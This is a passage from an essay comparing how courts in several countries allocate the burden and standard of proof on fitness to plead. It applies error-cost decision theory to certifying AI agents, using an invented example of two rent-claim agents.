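Oklahoma set a higher bar than California, requiring defendants to prove unfitness by "clear and convincing evidence", an American standard between the civil and criminal ones. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cooper v. Oklahoma* (1996), the defendant faced the death penalty for killing a man during a burglary. Judges considered his fitness five times, and the first judge found him unfit and sent him to a state hospital for about three months. On the first day of the trial, a psychologist testified that Cooper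 was unfit but could probably recover within six weeks with aggressive treatment. The trial judge did not dispute the diagnosis but went ahead with the trial. Cooper spent much of it crouching in the fetal position and talking to himself.

The justices unanimously held that a state may not try a defendant who has shown that he is probably unfit. Only four of the fifty states required more proof than that. The justices also compared the two possible mistakes. A defendant whom a court wrongly finds fit may be unable to use the other rights that make a trial fair. If a defendant fakes unfitness and fools the court, the state loses time and money, but it can correct the mistake later. The justices thought that few people could keep up the pretence for long under professional care. They said that the difficulty of detecting faking might justify putting the burden of proof on the defendant, but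 not an especially high standard of proof as well.

Ninety years before *Cooper*, an Alabama judge ranked the mistakes in the same order. *Re-Evaluating Competence to Stand Trial* (Collins, 2019) quotes his view in *United States v. Chisholm* (1906) that trying someone unable to make a defence is "a more grievous error" than letting a guilty person escape. But he told the jury that the defendant had only to raise a reasonable doubt about his fitness. Under that rule a court would refuse to try many defendants who would go to trial under *Cooper*, so judges can agree about which mistake is worse and still require different amounts of proof.

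*Cooper* is consistent with the English rule when the defence alleges unfitness, and the justices cited *Podola* in support. It is less consistent with the rule when the prosecution alleges unfitness, because an English court can then try a defendant who is probably unfit. The Supreme Court rejected that result in Oklahoma, but Cooper's lawyers were trying to prevent a trial, whereas an English defendant who resists the prosecution's allegation wants one.

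### How the federal courts divide now

*Medina* and *Cooper* concerned state laws. In federal cases, a statute of 1984 sets the standard at the balance of probabilities but does not specify who bears the burden. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in *Cooper* that the accused does, but the remark was not part of the decision. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Marks* (2025), the judges described how the federal appeal courts had divided:

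- The Fourth and Eighth Circuits make the defendant prove unfitness.
- The Third, Fifth and Ninth Circuits make the government prove fitness.
- The Seventh Circuit seems to have conflicting decisions.
- The Second and Sixth Circuits have left the question open, and the Eleventh did so again in *Marks*.

Zent (2024), in *Competency to Stand Trial*, divides the circuits a little differently. She adds the Tenth Circuit to those that put the burden on the defendant, relying on a 1975 case that predates the statute. She also reads an earlier Eleventh Circuit decision as putting the burden on whoever raises the issue, but the judges in *Marks* read that decision narrowly, as being about a defendant who wanted to withdraw a guilty plea.

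Steven Marks, an autistic man who had pleaded guilty to a child sex offence, argued that the trial court should have made the government prove he was fit. The appeal judges held that the burden of proof made no difference because, although the experts had disagreed sharply, the trial judge had believed the government's experts and had never described the evidence as evenly balanced. The Third Circuit was more cautious in *DiGilio*, refusing to uphold the finding of fitness because the burden might have decided a close case.

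Judge Tjoflat agreed with the result in *Marks* but thought the disagreement between the circuits was misguided. Under the statute, a court suspends the case only if it finds that the defendant is probably unfit. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the court cannot make that finding, so the case continues. He found it "perplexing" that three circuits require the government to prove fitness, because their decisions derive from cases under an older statute without this wording. His reading seems right, and *Medina* had already weakened the constitutional argument for the *DiGilio* rule. That rule now has little support in federal law apart from the decisions of the circuits that still follow it.

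Tjoflat conceded that a burden could matter in one "bizarre" situation. The government might have the burden of proving unfitness but argue that the defendant is fit, while the judge sees enough evidence of unfitness anyway. Tjoflat inferred that burdens do not belong in these hearings. The Law Commission proposes nearly the same arrangement when only the court raises the issue, except that the prosecution would have to argue for unfitness. An Illinois statute that the Third Circuit cited in *DiGilio* also put the burden on the prosecution when the court raised the issue, so legislators have at least addressed the case that English law leaves unsettled.

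### Canada

Canadian law shares the English presumption of fitness and burden of proof, but it uses one standard of proof instead of two. In the New Brunswick Court of Appeal's *R. v. Daley* (2019), Chief Justice Richard explained that courts presume an accused person fit, and that whoever alleges unfitness must prove it on the balance of probabilities. Robert Daley was 83 and had dementia when he went on trial for a sexual offence allegedly committed between 2009 and 2012. His family doctor and a neurologist thought him unfit, but a forensic psychiatrist disagreed. The jury found him unfit, and the appeal court upheld the verdict.

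An English court would have used the same burden and standard, because the defence alleged unfitness. The two countries differ when the prosecution alleges it. A Canadian court will not try a defendant it thinks is 60 per cent likely to be unfit, whichever side raised the issue.

Canadian judges instead protect defendants who want a trial by keeping the test of fitness easy to meet. In *Taylor* (1992), which Richard quotes, an Ontario judge warned that a high threshold would stop the trials of people who understood the process and were anxious to finish it. Under the *Taylor* test, an accused person can be fit even if they cannot act in their own best interests. A certifier can likewise change either what a developer must prove, for example by requiring a lower rate of serious errors, or how sure the certifier must be that the developer has proved it.

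### Australia and Scotland

In the Australian case of *Presser* (1958), best known for its list of what a defendant must be able to do, the judge also considered the burden of proof. He thought an inquiry into fitness was unlike a dispute between two parties, so ideas about who must prove what "would seem to be foreign" to it. Queensland Courts prefer this view to the English rule. But they also list decisions from Western Australia and the Northern Territory alongside *Podola* and *Robertson* as authority for the two standards, so Australian law is not uniform.

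Even when neither party bears the burden, the court needs a default for evenly balanced cases. Under both the *Presser* approach and Tjoflat's, the jury or judge must be satisfied that the defendant is probably unfit before stopping the trial, so these cases go to trial, as they do in England.

The reasoning in *Podola* came from Scotland, which now has a statutory test. Under section 53F of the Criminal Procedure (Scotland) Act 1995, which the Scottish Parliament added in 2010, a person is unfit if it is established on the balance of probabilities that a mental or physical condition prevents them from participating effectively in a trial. Being unable to remember the alleged events is not enough by itself. The section does not specify who must establish unfitness, so an accused who pleads it must presumably still justify the plea, as the older rule required.

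### The rules compared

| Place | Presumption or default | Who must prove what | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Fit | Whoever alleges unfitness must prove it | Balance of probabilities for the defence, beyond reasonable doubt for the prosecution |
| US federal courts, Third, Fifth and Ninth Circuits | No trial if a real doubt remains evenly balanced | The government must prove fitness | Balance of probabilities |
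| US federal courts, Fourth and Eighth Circuits | Trial unless the court finds unfitness | The defendant must prove unfitness | Balance of probabilities |
| California, as in *Medina* | Fit | Whoever alleges unfitness must prove it | Balance of probabilities |
| Canada | Fit | Whoever alleges unfitness must prove it | Balance of probabilities |
| Australia, on the *Presser* view | Trial unless the court finds unfitness | Neither side bears a burden | Balance of probabilities |
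| Scotland | Trial unless unfitness is established | The statute names nobody | Balance of probabilities |

England is the only place in the table with a different standard for each side. That makes its rule unusual but not necessarily worse, because comparing rules cannot show which produces fewer errors. Zent cites figures suggesting that American defence lawyers question fitness in 8 to 15 per cent of cases, and that courts find the defendant unfit in roughly 20 to 30 per cent of those. The figures do not measure how many findings were correct.

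If courts in the Third Circuit found 30 of every 100 defendants they assessed to be unfit, and courts in the Fourth Circuit found only 25, the Fourth might be trying five people who cannot follow their trials, or the Third might be excusing five who can. Researchers would need a more reliable measure of fitness than the hearings to find out which, and the psychiatrists who might supply one are often the same experts who disagree in court.

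## The cost of errors and the standard of proof

A decision-maker can use decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, to set a standard of proof without counting the courts' past mistakes. The decision-maker estimates how much harm each kind of mistake would do and calculates from this how sure to be before acting.

### From the cost of mistakes to a standard of proof

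A certifier can err by approving an unfit system, with loss H, or by refusing a fit one, with loss L. Each loss is measured against the outcome of the correct decision. The probability that the system is fit, given the evidence, is p.

If the certifier approves the system, the chance that it is unfit is 1 − p, so the expected loss (the average over many such decisions) is (1 − p)H. If the certifier refuses, the chance that the system was fit after all is p, and the expected loss is pL. Approval is the better choice when

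(1 − p)H < pL.

Adding pH to both sides gives H < p(H + L), and therefore

p > H / (H + L).

If wrongful certification and wrongful refusal are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the civil standard, and the certifier should approve any system that is more likely fit than not. If wrongful certification is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 per cent, which can stand in for the criminal standard.

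John Kaplan, an American law professor, applied this reasoning to juries in 1968. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on his article, *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, his formula is that a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 1/(1 + Dg/Di). Di is the disutility, or badness, of convicting an innocent person, and Dg is the disutility of acquitting a guilty one. Multiplying the top and bottom by Di gives Di/(Di + Dg), which is the same rule with different letters.

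Even a court that does its best to find the truth will make some mistakes, and it may accept more of one kind to avoid a few of the other.

Only the ratio of the two losses affects the threshold. If both losses become ten times as large, the threshold stays where it was. High stakes, which lawyers often cite to defend the high criminal standard, make wrongful acquittals worse too, as Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof*. So the importance of an AI system's job justifies a strict standard only if someone shows that wrongful certification becomes worse faster than wrongful refusal does as the job becomes more important.

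### How a standard changes behaviour

Kaplan's rule considers each case only once it reaches court. Kaplow's main objection is that a standard of proof also changes what people do beforehand. When courts judge past conduct, a lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of mistaken lawsuits. The best standard then depends on how many people would change their behaviour, which has very little to do with how likely a particular defendant is to have done something wrong.

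Demanding stronger proof can lead courts to punish more innocent people because it weakens deterrence. There are then more crimes, the police open more investigations, and more innocent people come under suspicion.

Licences are different because they concern future conduct. Kaplow thinks the best threshold for them comes close to a direct weighing of the two mistakes, as in medicine. Doctors need much stronger evidence before giving a dangerous cancer treatment than before recommending a vitamin. Likewise, an examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous cargo than of an ordinary motorist. But a licensing rule can also affect earlier decisions, such as whether a drug company pays for research. In such cases, Kaplow would weigh the effects on behaviour as well as the consequences of the mistakes.

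Certifying an AI system is a mixed case too. Suppose, for illustration, that fit systems pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time and unfit ones pass it 20 per cent of the time. If only 30 of every 100 systems that developers submit are fit, 27 fit systems and 14 unfit ones will pass, so a system that passes is about 66 per cent likely to be fit. Now suppose a stricter rule persuades some developers not to submit their weaker systems, and half of those submitted are fit. A system that passes the same test is then about 82 per cent likely to be fit.

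The same strictness might deter the developer of a good system from applying. The public would lose the use of that system, and the loss would never appear in the certifier's records. Kaplow admits that the quantities in his analysis would be hard to determine. A certifier could reasonably start with H/(H + L) and adjust it using evidence about how developers respond.

### The English standards as a response to error costs

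The formula suggests an explanation for the two English standards. It is a reconstruction, because the courts gave different reasons.

A court deciding on fitness may wrongly stop the trial of a fit defendant or try an unfit one. On Kaplan's reasoning, it should stop the trial only if the probability of unfitness is high enough to justify the risk of stopping it wrongly.

When the defence alleges unfitness, the defendant is asking to avoid the trial. If the court wrongly agrees, the public loses a full trial of the charge, but the defendant loses nothing he wanted to keep. If this mistake is about as bad as trying an unfit person, the right standard is the balance of probabilities.

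When the prosecution alleges that a defendant is unfit to plead and he disputes it, a wrong finding of unfitness deprives him of what Lord Parker, in *Regina v Robertson*, called the "right of being tried", and may put him in hospital. If that mistake is 19 times as bad as trying an unfit person who wants to be tried, the prosecution should have to make the court 95 per cent sure that the defendant is unfit.

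The loss was even greater when the court decided *Podola*. According to a passage quoted in *R v Burles*, every finding of unfitness before the 1964 Act led to detention at Her Majesty's Pleasure, "this much dreaded order".

The reconstruction explains the direction of the difference better than its size. Nineteen to one is a high ratio, particularly as a defendant's wish for a trial may itself come from a delusion. Courts can also now release an unfit defendant without conditions, so a wrong finding of unfitness does less harm than it did in 1959. If error costs had set the prosecution's standard, one would expect it to have fallen since then, but it has not.

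The standard of proof for the defence is also open to question. In *Cooper*, the U.S. Supreme Court called the consequences of wrongly trying an unfit defendant "dire" and the injury to the state from being fooled by a fit one "modest". If trying an unfit defendant is three times as bad as excusing a fit one, the court should stop the trial whenever the chance of unfitness is above 25 per cent. By the same reasoning, the English standard of 50 per cent is right only if the two mistakes are about equally bad.

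Courts elsewhere have not followed this logic either. In *In re Bye*, the Californian case that Vernia describes, the civil standard was enough to deny the defendant a trial he wanted. In England the two standards seem to come from general criminal practice, so the reconstruction gives Parliament a reason to keep them but does not explain their origin.

### An agent that decides benefit claims

In this invented example, a government department wants an AI agent to decide 200,000 claims a year for help with rent. An agent is fit to act if it makes serious errors no more often than experienced staff do, reports truthfully, and stops when a supervisor tells it to. Two companies, Alder and Birch, each offer an agent, and a tenants' charity objects to both. After considering all the evidence, the certifier thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Alder's agent is unfit and an 80 per cent chance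 that Birch's is.

Here is what happens under four possible rules, taking 95 per cent as the criminal standard.

| Rule | Chance of fitness needed for approval | Alder (30% likely unfit) | Birch (80% likely unfit) | Losses that would justify the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objector must prove unfitness beyond reasonable doubt | More than 5% | Certified | Certified | Wrongful refusal is 19 times as bad |
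| The objector must prove unfitness on the balance of probabilities | At least 50% | Certified | Refused | The mistakes are equally bad |
| The developer must prove fitness on the balance of probabilities | More than 50% | Certified | Refused | The mistakes are equally bad |
| The developer must prove fitness beyond reasonable doubt | At least 95% | Refused | Refused | Wrongful certification is 19 times as bad |

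The top row is the English rule for a prosecutor who alleges unfitness. If the certifier copied it, the department would still use Birch's agent even after the charity had shown that it was 80 per cent likely to be unfit. That would make sense only if keeping out a fit agent did 19 times as much damage as letting in an unfit one.

To choose between the rules, the certifier needs estimates of H and L. Suppose an unfit agent would wrongly refuse 8,000 claims a year, and each refusal would cost the tenant £5,000 in debts, moving costs and lost work, for a total of £40 million. The agent would also save the department £10 million in staff time, so H, the net loss from certifying it, is £30 million. Kaplow likewise subtracts the benefits of a harmful activity from its harm.

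Refusing a fit agent would lose the saving of £10 million, so L is £10 million. This is a real loss because the money could have gone to tenants. The MIT notes make a similar point about civil trials, where an injured person who is refused compensation because the evidence is weak still has to bear the cost.

With these figures the threshold is 30/(30 + 10), or 75 per cent. Alder's agent is 70 per cent likely to be fit, so the certifier should refuse it even though it is probably fit. The expected loss is £9 million from approving it (30 per cent of £30 million) and £7 million from refusing it (70 per cent of £10 million).

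Neither version of the balance of probabilities gives this result. The criminal standard does if the developer bears the burden, but it would also exclude an agent that was 90 per cent likely to be fit. Refusing that agent has an expected loss of £9 million, while approving it has an expected loss of £3 million.

A standard between the two would suit these losses better. Kaplow mentions that some people loosely associate 75 per cent with "clear and convincing evidence". Oklahoma lost the right to impose that standard on defendants in *Cooper*. It was unfair to a defendant who was probably unfit, but it may still suit a company that wants to sell an agent.

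### When it matters who bears the burden

If the standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, Alder and Birch get the same results whether the charity must prove unfitness or the developer must prove fitness. The two rules give different results only if the evidence is evenly balanced (the situation behind the equipoise argument in *DiGilio*) or if there is no evidence.

Evidence may be missing more often for AI systems than for defendants. Doctors have usually examined a defendant by the time a judge decides on his fitness, but a new agent might come with only its developer's description. If the charity has to prove unfitness and cannot get access to the agent, the department can start using an agent that nobody outside the company has tested.

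At the criminal standard of proof, the outcome of most cases depends on who bears the burden. If the chance that an agent is unfit is between 5 and 95 per cent, the certifier must approve it when the objector bears the burden and refuse it when the developer does.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Cooper* to explain why it had accepted California's rule but would not accept Oklahoma's. Oklahoma's rule affected every defendant who had shown that he was probably unfit, but not clearly enough.

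The justices added that a higher standard only moves the risk of mistakes from one party to the other, without making mistakes less likely. It can even make them more common. Imagine 100 agents like Alder's, each 70 per cent likely to be fit. If objectors have to prove unfitness beyond reasonable doubt, the certifier approves all 100, and about 30 of those decisions are wrong. If the developers have to prove fitness beyond reasonable doubt, the certifier refuses all 100, and about 70 decisions are wrong. The second rule is better only if a wrongful certification is more than about 2.3 times (70/30) as bad as a wrongful refusal.

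### Putting a number on "sure"

Courts refuse to say what percentage amounts to proof beyond reasonable doubt, so using 95 per cent may seem wrong. The classic argument against numbers in trials is Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He thought that lawyers had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods, and that even if these methods made trials more accurate, they would conflict too deeply with other values for general use.

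Kaplan had two reasons for not giving jurors a figure. Telling them to convict at 99.5 per cent would sound like telling them to convict one innocent person in every 200. (The MIT notes have "guilty" instead of "innocent", which must be a slip.) He also thought that the right figure would vary with the crime and even with the defendant.

The comparison of Alder and Birch gives the same four pairs of results at any figure above 80 per cent, including 95. The exact figure matters more when a developer decides how much testing to do. Kaplow points out that evidence might often reach 95 per cent, but that a requirement of 99 or 99.99 per cent would be impossible to meet in most cases.

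Tribe's worry about other values also has less force for a certifier. A criminal trial publicly condemns a person, and many people would find it offensive to condemn someone at an agreed risk of error. Refusing to deploy an AI agent does not condemn it. The tenants may dislike an official figure for the risk they have to run, but if the certifier keeps the figure vague, they still run a risk and have nothing definite to challenge.

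A single figure can still mislead when fitness has several parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a puzzle about a plaintiff who must prove two independent claims. If each is 70 per cent likely, the plaintiff has proved each on the balance of probabilities, but the chance that both are true is only 49 per cent.

A developer could be in the same position after proving that an agent is probably competent and probably ready for oversight. The certifier should therefore apply the threshold to competence and readiness combined. American criminal law does something like this. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) explain that both the defendant's guilt as a whole and every element of the offence must meet the criminal standard.

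### Probable but thin evidence

Some philosophers think that no probability, however high, is enough for proof. The encyclopaedia gives the example of a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners kill a guard and one takes no part. A prisoner chosen at random is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but most people would not convict him on that alone.

Suppose Alder shows that 96 of the last 100 agents it built were fit, but offers no test of the new one. Judged by that record alone, the new agent meets the criminal standard. But the certifier could just as reasonably compare it with other companies' agents for deciding benefit claims, of which perhaps only 60 per cent were fit. The certifier cannot tell from these figures which comparison is right.

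According to the encyclopaedia, Nance replies that a court should expect reasonably complete evidence, meaning what a conscientious investigation would have produced. This doesn't help much in the prison-yard case, where no more evidence exists. It works much better against Alder, which could have tested its agent and chose not to. A certifier can keep the threshold and also require test results for the agent itself. The number of tests needed to meet each standard is a statistical question.

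### Losses that nobody can measure

The harder objection is that nobody knows H when the worst outcome is a rare catastrophe. Suppose an unfit agent has a small chance of damaging the national payments system, at a cost of £10 billion. The certifier can account for this by using the average value of H, but the result then depends heavily on a guess.

| Chance that an unfit agent causes the catastrophe | Average value of H | Threshold for approval |
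|---|---|---|
| None | £30 million | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | £40 million | 80% |
| 1 in 100 | £130 million | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | £1,027 million | 99% |

The certifier cannot learn from any record of past cases whether to accept a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10 chance that an agent is unfit, and that choice determines whether an agent that is 90 per cent likely to be fit goes into use.

The certifier can partly avoid the problem by calculating the value of H at which approval and refusal have the same expected loss. For an agent that is 99 per cent likely to be fit, with L at £10 million, that value is £990 million. The certifier then needs to know only whether H is above or below it, and people who disagree widely about the exact size of H may still agree about this. If they do not, they at least know that their dispute is about the harm and that more testing of the agent's accuracy will not settle it.

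It may also be possible to reduce H. Suppose staff review every claim the agent refuses, at a cost of £2 million a year, and this cuts the harm from each wrongful refusal from £5,000 to £2,000. The harm from an unfit agent falls to £16 million and the saving in staff time falls to £8 million, so H and L are both £8 million. The threshold drops to 50 per cent and the certifier can approve Alder's agent. This works only if the agent sends every refusal to the staff and obeys their corrections, so the certifier might reasonably demand stronger proof of oversight-readiness than of competence.

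Courts have less room for such compromises because, according to the MIT notes, they cannot find a defendant partly liable in proportion to the evidence. English criminal courts do have some flexibility over fitness. According to the ICLR (2016) law report of *Orr*, a defendant who is unfit for cross-examination is not necessarily unfit to plead, because a separate provision covers people whose condition makes it undesirable for them to give evidence.

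A certifier can go much further and approve an agent for some tasks but not others. Starting with fewer claims would produce evidence but would not lower the threshold, because H and L would shrink together. Staff review doesn't help with damage that is complete before anyone notices it. The department would do better to give the agent no access to the payments system, so that the certifier does not have to guess how likely the catastrophe is.

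## Where a developer's position differs from a prosecutor's

English judges made the rule on fitness to plead for defendants, so applying it to AI systems is an argument by analogy. The analogy is only as strong as the similarity between the parties, and a developer asking for approval resembles a prosecutor alleging unfitness in few of the ways that matter.

### Three ways to carry the rule over

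The rule can be applied literally by replacing "defendant" with "system". The certifier would then presume every system fit, and objectors such as the tenants' charity would have to prove otherwise. As the example of the rent agents showed, the certifier would approve Birch's agent under the criminal standard, although it is probably unfit. Under either standard, the certifier would approve an agent that nobody outside the company had examined.

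Another way is to match the parties by role. The state is the stronger party in a prosecution, and a developer is usually stronger than the people who object to its product, so Birch would take on the prosecution's standard and have to prove its agent fit beyond reasonable doubt. But an English prosecutor has to prove *unfitness* to that standard. Applying it to fitness gives the *Halsbury's* reading that the Law Commission rejected, under which a small chance of unfitness is enough to lose. For a new kind of system, perhaps no amount of testing could make the certifier sure, so the rule would amount to a ban.

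The parties' relative strength is a poor guide to the standard of proof in any case. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), each party must usually prove its own claims, with exceptions for weak parties such as consumers. Those exceptions affect who has to prove something, which is separate from how sure the judge must be. If Alder were a firm of three people and the charity had a large legal department, setting the standard by strength would let Alder's agent in on weaker evidence, though the tenants would run the same risk.

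The third way carries over the reason for the rule, or at least the reason suggested by the harm that errors cause. The higher standard applies to a party who would make others bear the harm of an error, such as a prosecutor, but not to a defendant who wants no trial. If a certifier wrongly believes Birch, the tenants lose money they need for rent, so Birch should have to meet a higher standard than someone who risks only their own money.

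A wrong finding for the defence also harms other people, because the public and any victim lose a full trial. Similarly, a charity that wrongly keeps out a fit agent harms the department and the tenants who would have had quicker decisions. So the certifier has to compare how much each mistake would harm the people who did not choose the risk, which leads back to the threshold H/(H + L).

With that repair, the third way is more defensible than the others. It explains why a developer should often have to meet a high standard, and why it shouldn't have to when the user would suffer most of the harm from an agent's mistakes, as when someone lets an agent manage their own diary. But it concerns only the standard of proof, and doesn't settle who should lose when there is little or no evidence.

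### The two positions compared

| | Prosecutor who alleges unfitness | Developer who seeks approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The defendant is unfit | The system is fit |
| Financial interest | Normally none | Sales |
| Who suffers if the claim is wrong | Mainly the defendant | Mainly users and other people |
| Who holds the evidence | Both sides, since doctors for each can examine the defendant | Mostly the developer |
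| Who chooses the tests | Doctors, guided by the Pritchard criteria | The developer, unless the certifier sets them |
| Duty to disclose unhelpful material | Yes, by statute | None that comes with the role |
| Opponent | The defence, usually with a lawyer | Often nobody |
| Reach of one mistake | One defendant | Every copy of the system |
| Undoing a mistake | An appeal, or sometimes a later trial | Withdrawal, which does not repair past harm |

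One large difference is the prosecutor's duty of disclosure. Under Part I of the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, a prosecutor must give the defence any material that might reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or assist the defendant's. If there is none, the prosecutor must say so in writing. A court can excuse the prosecutor if disclosure would be against the public interest. Being a developer does not by itself create such a duty, so it has to come from a contract, a licensing scheme or a statute about AI.

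Even a duty to disclose may not ensure disclosure. *Tackling Disclosure in the Criminal Courts* (Bahra and Ramble, 2019) describes the case of Judith Ward, in which three government scientists deliberately withheld experimental data because it might damage the prosecution's case. Ward had not tried to appeal, and the Court of Appeal overturned her convictions only after the Home Secretary, worried about the scientific evidence, referred the case to it in 1991. An engineer at Birch who finds a bad result has more reason to keep quiet than those scientists did, because Birch has a product to sell.

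Choosing the tests gives a developer a further advantage. In the earlier example of a test that fit systems pass 90 per cent of the time and unfit ones 20 per cent, one pass raised the chance of fitness from 30 to about 66 per cent. If a developer runs ten such tests and reports a single pass, the chance rises only to about 32 per cent, because an unfit system will pass at least one of the ten about 89 per cent of the time, assuming the results are independent. The certifier cannot correct for this without knowing how many tests the developer ran.

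A defendant who resists an allegation of unfitness has a lawyer who can question the prosecution's doctors and call others. The Law Commission thinks a court needs that contest before finding a defendant unfit. A developer may face no opponent, and if it certifies its own system, there is no independent judge either.

A wrong decision about an AI system can also have much wider effects than a wrong decision about a defendant. Courts in England and Wales find roughly 100 people unfit to plead each year, according to the Law Commission. If ten of those findings were wrong, ten people would suffer, and the mistakes would come from different doctors and judges. If a certifier approves one agent that is 10 per cent likely to be unfit, and every department uses it, probably nothing will go wrong, but an unfit agent would fail in every department at once.

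Copying a system increases both the harm from approving it when it is unfit and the loss to users from refusing it when it is fit. Copying therefore justifies a stricter standard only when the harm grows faster than the number of copies, for example because no department still employs staff who could take over. Copying also makes careful testing more practical, since one assessment covers every identical copy, whereas doctors have to examine each defendant separately.

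Mistakes about fitness can be only partly undone, whether they concern a defendant or an AI system. A defendant can appeal against a wrong finding of unfitness, but he cannot get back the months he spent in hospital. The Commission would also let a recovered defendant apply for the trial he missed. A department can switch off a bad agent quickly, but that does not return evicted tenants to their homes. If the developer has published the system for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy.

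Developers do face pressure that prosecutors mostly escape, because customers can leave a company whose agent fails and injured people may be able to sue it. This gives developers a real reason to test well, but a weak one when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay, or when the people at risk are not its customers, as in Birch's case, where the customer is the department.

### The party that holds the evidence

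In a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, Judge Weeramantry argued that the party with the information should have to prove its activity safe. The dispute began in 1973, when New Zealand sued France over atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court closed the case in 1974 after France promised to stop the atmospheric tests, but it left New Zealand free to return if the basis of the judgment changed. When France began a new series of underground tests in 1995, New Zealand returned to the court, fearing that the explosions would crack the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa and release radioactive waste into the sea.

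New Zealand had trouble getting evidence. By its account, France had not released the locations of the test shafts, and had allowed only three limited scientific missions to Mururoa and none to Fangataufa, where the larger explosions took place. Weeramantry wrote that New Zealand had done its best, but "France is in possession of the actual information". He thought environmental law could not work unless it dealt with this difficulty.

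Weeramantry would first require the objector to show that the danger is a reasonable possibility. The burden would then shift to whoever claims that the activity is safe. In the terms used for fitness to plead, the objector bears an evidential burden and the other party bears the legal one. Weeramantry thought this approach was well enough established for the court to use, but he did not rely on it because he found that New Zealand had shown enough at that preliminary stage even if it bore the burden itself.

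The International Court of Justice rejected New Zealand's request by 12 votes to 3 because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. The court therefore did not rule on the argument about proof. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina made a version of that argument, saying that a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof, and the court disagreed. A certifier can therefore use Weeramantry's reasoning but cannot claim that international law requires it.

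The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the principle to the risk of human extinction from AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, and conclude that states have a duty to regulate AI. That duty does not settle who bears the burden of proof, because a state could regulate AI and still require objectors to prove each system unfit.

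One might reply to Weeramantry that a shortage of information calls for disclosure. The certifier could make Birch hand over its records and leave the burden on the charity. New Zealand itself would have accepted a ruling that France must carry out an environmental assessment before testing. But an order to disclose reaches only evidence that already exists. If the charity bears the burden, Birch does well to run few tests, because gaps in the evidence count in its favour. If Birch bears it, the same gaps count against it. (Justice O'Connor worried in *Medina* about a similar incentive for defendants to avoid psychiatrists.)

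This seems to me the best reason for giving the developer the legal burden, and it holds whatever the standard of proof.

Courts sometimes shift the burden for similar reasons after an accident. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that makes the defendant prove they took proper care when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. It helps injured people when direct evidence is hard to get. *Acting with AI* (2026) would extend the idea to AI agents by letting a court shift the burden to whoever controlled the logging if the logs are missing or self-serving. A certifier has to decide before any accident, when outsiders are likely to know even less.

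### Why courts presume that people are fit

Applying the rule literally to AI requires a reason to presume a system fit before anyone has examined it. For people, one reason is liberty. Some respondents to the Law Commission's consultation called the presumption "a potentially important protector of liberty". Without it, a defendant could be denied a trial because he could not prove that his mind was sound. An AI system that stays out of use does not lose its liberty. Even someone who thinks AI systems may have interests would have to explain how waiting for approval harms them.

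Another reason for the presumption is equal status. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee that monitors it criticises systems that deny people legal capacity because of deficits in their mental capacity. The Commission concedes that both the present law on unfitness and its own proposals do this. The presumption at least gives every defendant the same starting point. No comparable principle requires a certifier to treat an untried agent as equal to one that has done the job for years.

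The presumption is also usually right. Courts make a hundred findings of unfitness a year among tens of thousands of Crown Court defendants, though they miss some unfit people, as *Ismael* shows. Most adults who can hold an ordinary conversation can also follow a trial, with help if necessary. In an AI agent, one ability is a less reliable sign of another. An agent might write a faultless letter to a tenant but misread the rent on the tenancy agreement. A certifier may also have no idea what share of new agents are fit for a particular job.

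The Commission kept the presumption of fitness even for young children, largely because full checks would need too many resources. A full check of an AI system is easier to justify because it covers every copy. It might still be excessive for a tool that only tidies spreadsheets, where presuming fitness could be sensible because so little can go wrong.

Someone who wants a wider presumption could base it on the freedom of developers and users rather than on any right of the system. Companies may generally sell what they make, adults may generally use the tools they like, and whoever wants to stop them has to give a reason. On this view the objector, not the developer, is asking for a change and so has to justify it, as the accused in *Russell* had to justify asking not to be tried.

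I find this argument persuasive when the user bears the risk, as with the agent that manages its owner's diary. It is much weaker for rent claims. The tenants did not choose Birch's agent and cannot take their claims elsewhere, and a department that decides who gets public money should have to justify its methods anyway. The argument also does not support making objectors meet the criminal standard. A company whose fit agent stays off the market loses sales, which is a real loss but far smaller than detention in hospital.

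### When the roles are reversed

A developer may call its own system unfit. Suppose Alder wants to withdraw an agent that the department has used for three years. This resembles a defence allegation of unfitness, which the defence must prove on the balance of probabilities under the English rule. Often a certifier could take the company's word, since companies seldom disparage their own products without cause. But Alder might want to escape from a contract that loses money, or to push the department towards a more expensive version. Its claim would then harm other people, including tenants whose claims pile up, and the certifier should ask for evidence. How much evidence it should ask for depends on whether anything can replace the agent.

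A regulator that wants a deployed system withdrawn looks more like a prosecutor, because a public body is alleging unfitness and the other side resists. If the English rule were applied literally, the regulator would have to prove unfitness beyond reasonable doubt, and Birch's agent, once deployed, would stay in use. A better model is the Law Commission's proposal for cases where only the court raises the issue, which requires proof only on the balance of probabilities when the court is protecting the defendant. A regulator may likewise be protecting tenants who cannot find out how the agent works.

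Withdrawing a system can do more damage than refusing it at the start. If the department no longer has staff to decide claims by hand, L is larger and the threshold for keeping the agent is lower. By then there is also more evidence, most of it held by the developer or the department. Weeramantry's two stages would suit this case quite well. The regulator would first point to incidents that make unfitness a real possibility, and the developer would then have to prove fitness again.

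Weeramantry also thought the court could consider provisionally halting the French tests while fuller evidence came in. A regulator could do something less drastic, such as letting the agent approve easy claims but not refuse any.

### Ability and willingness

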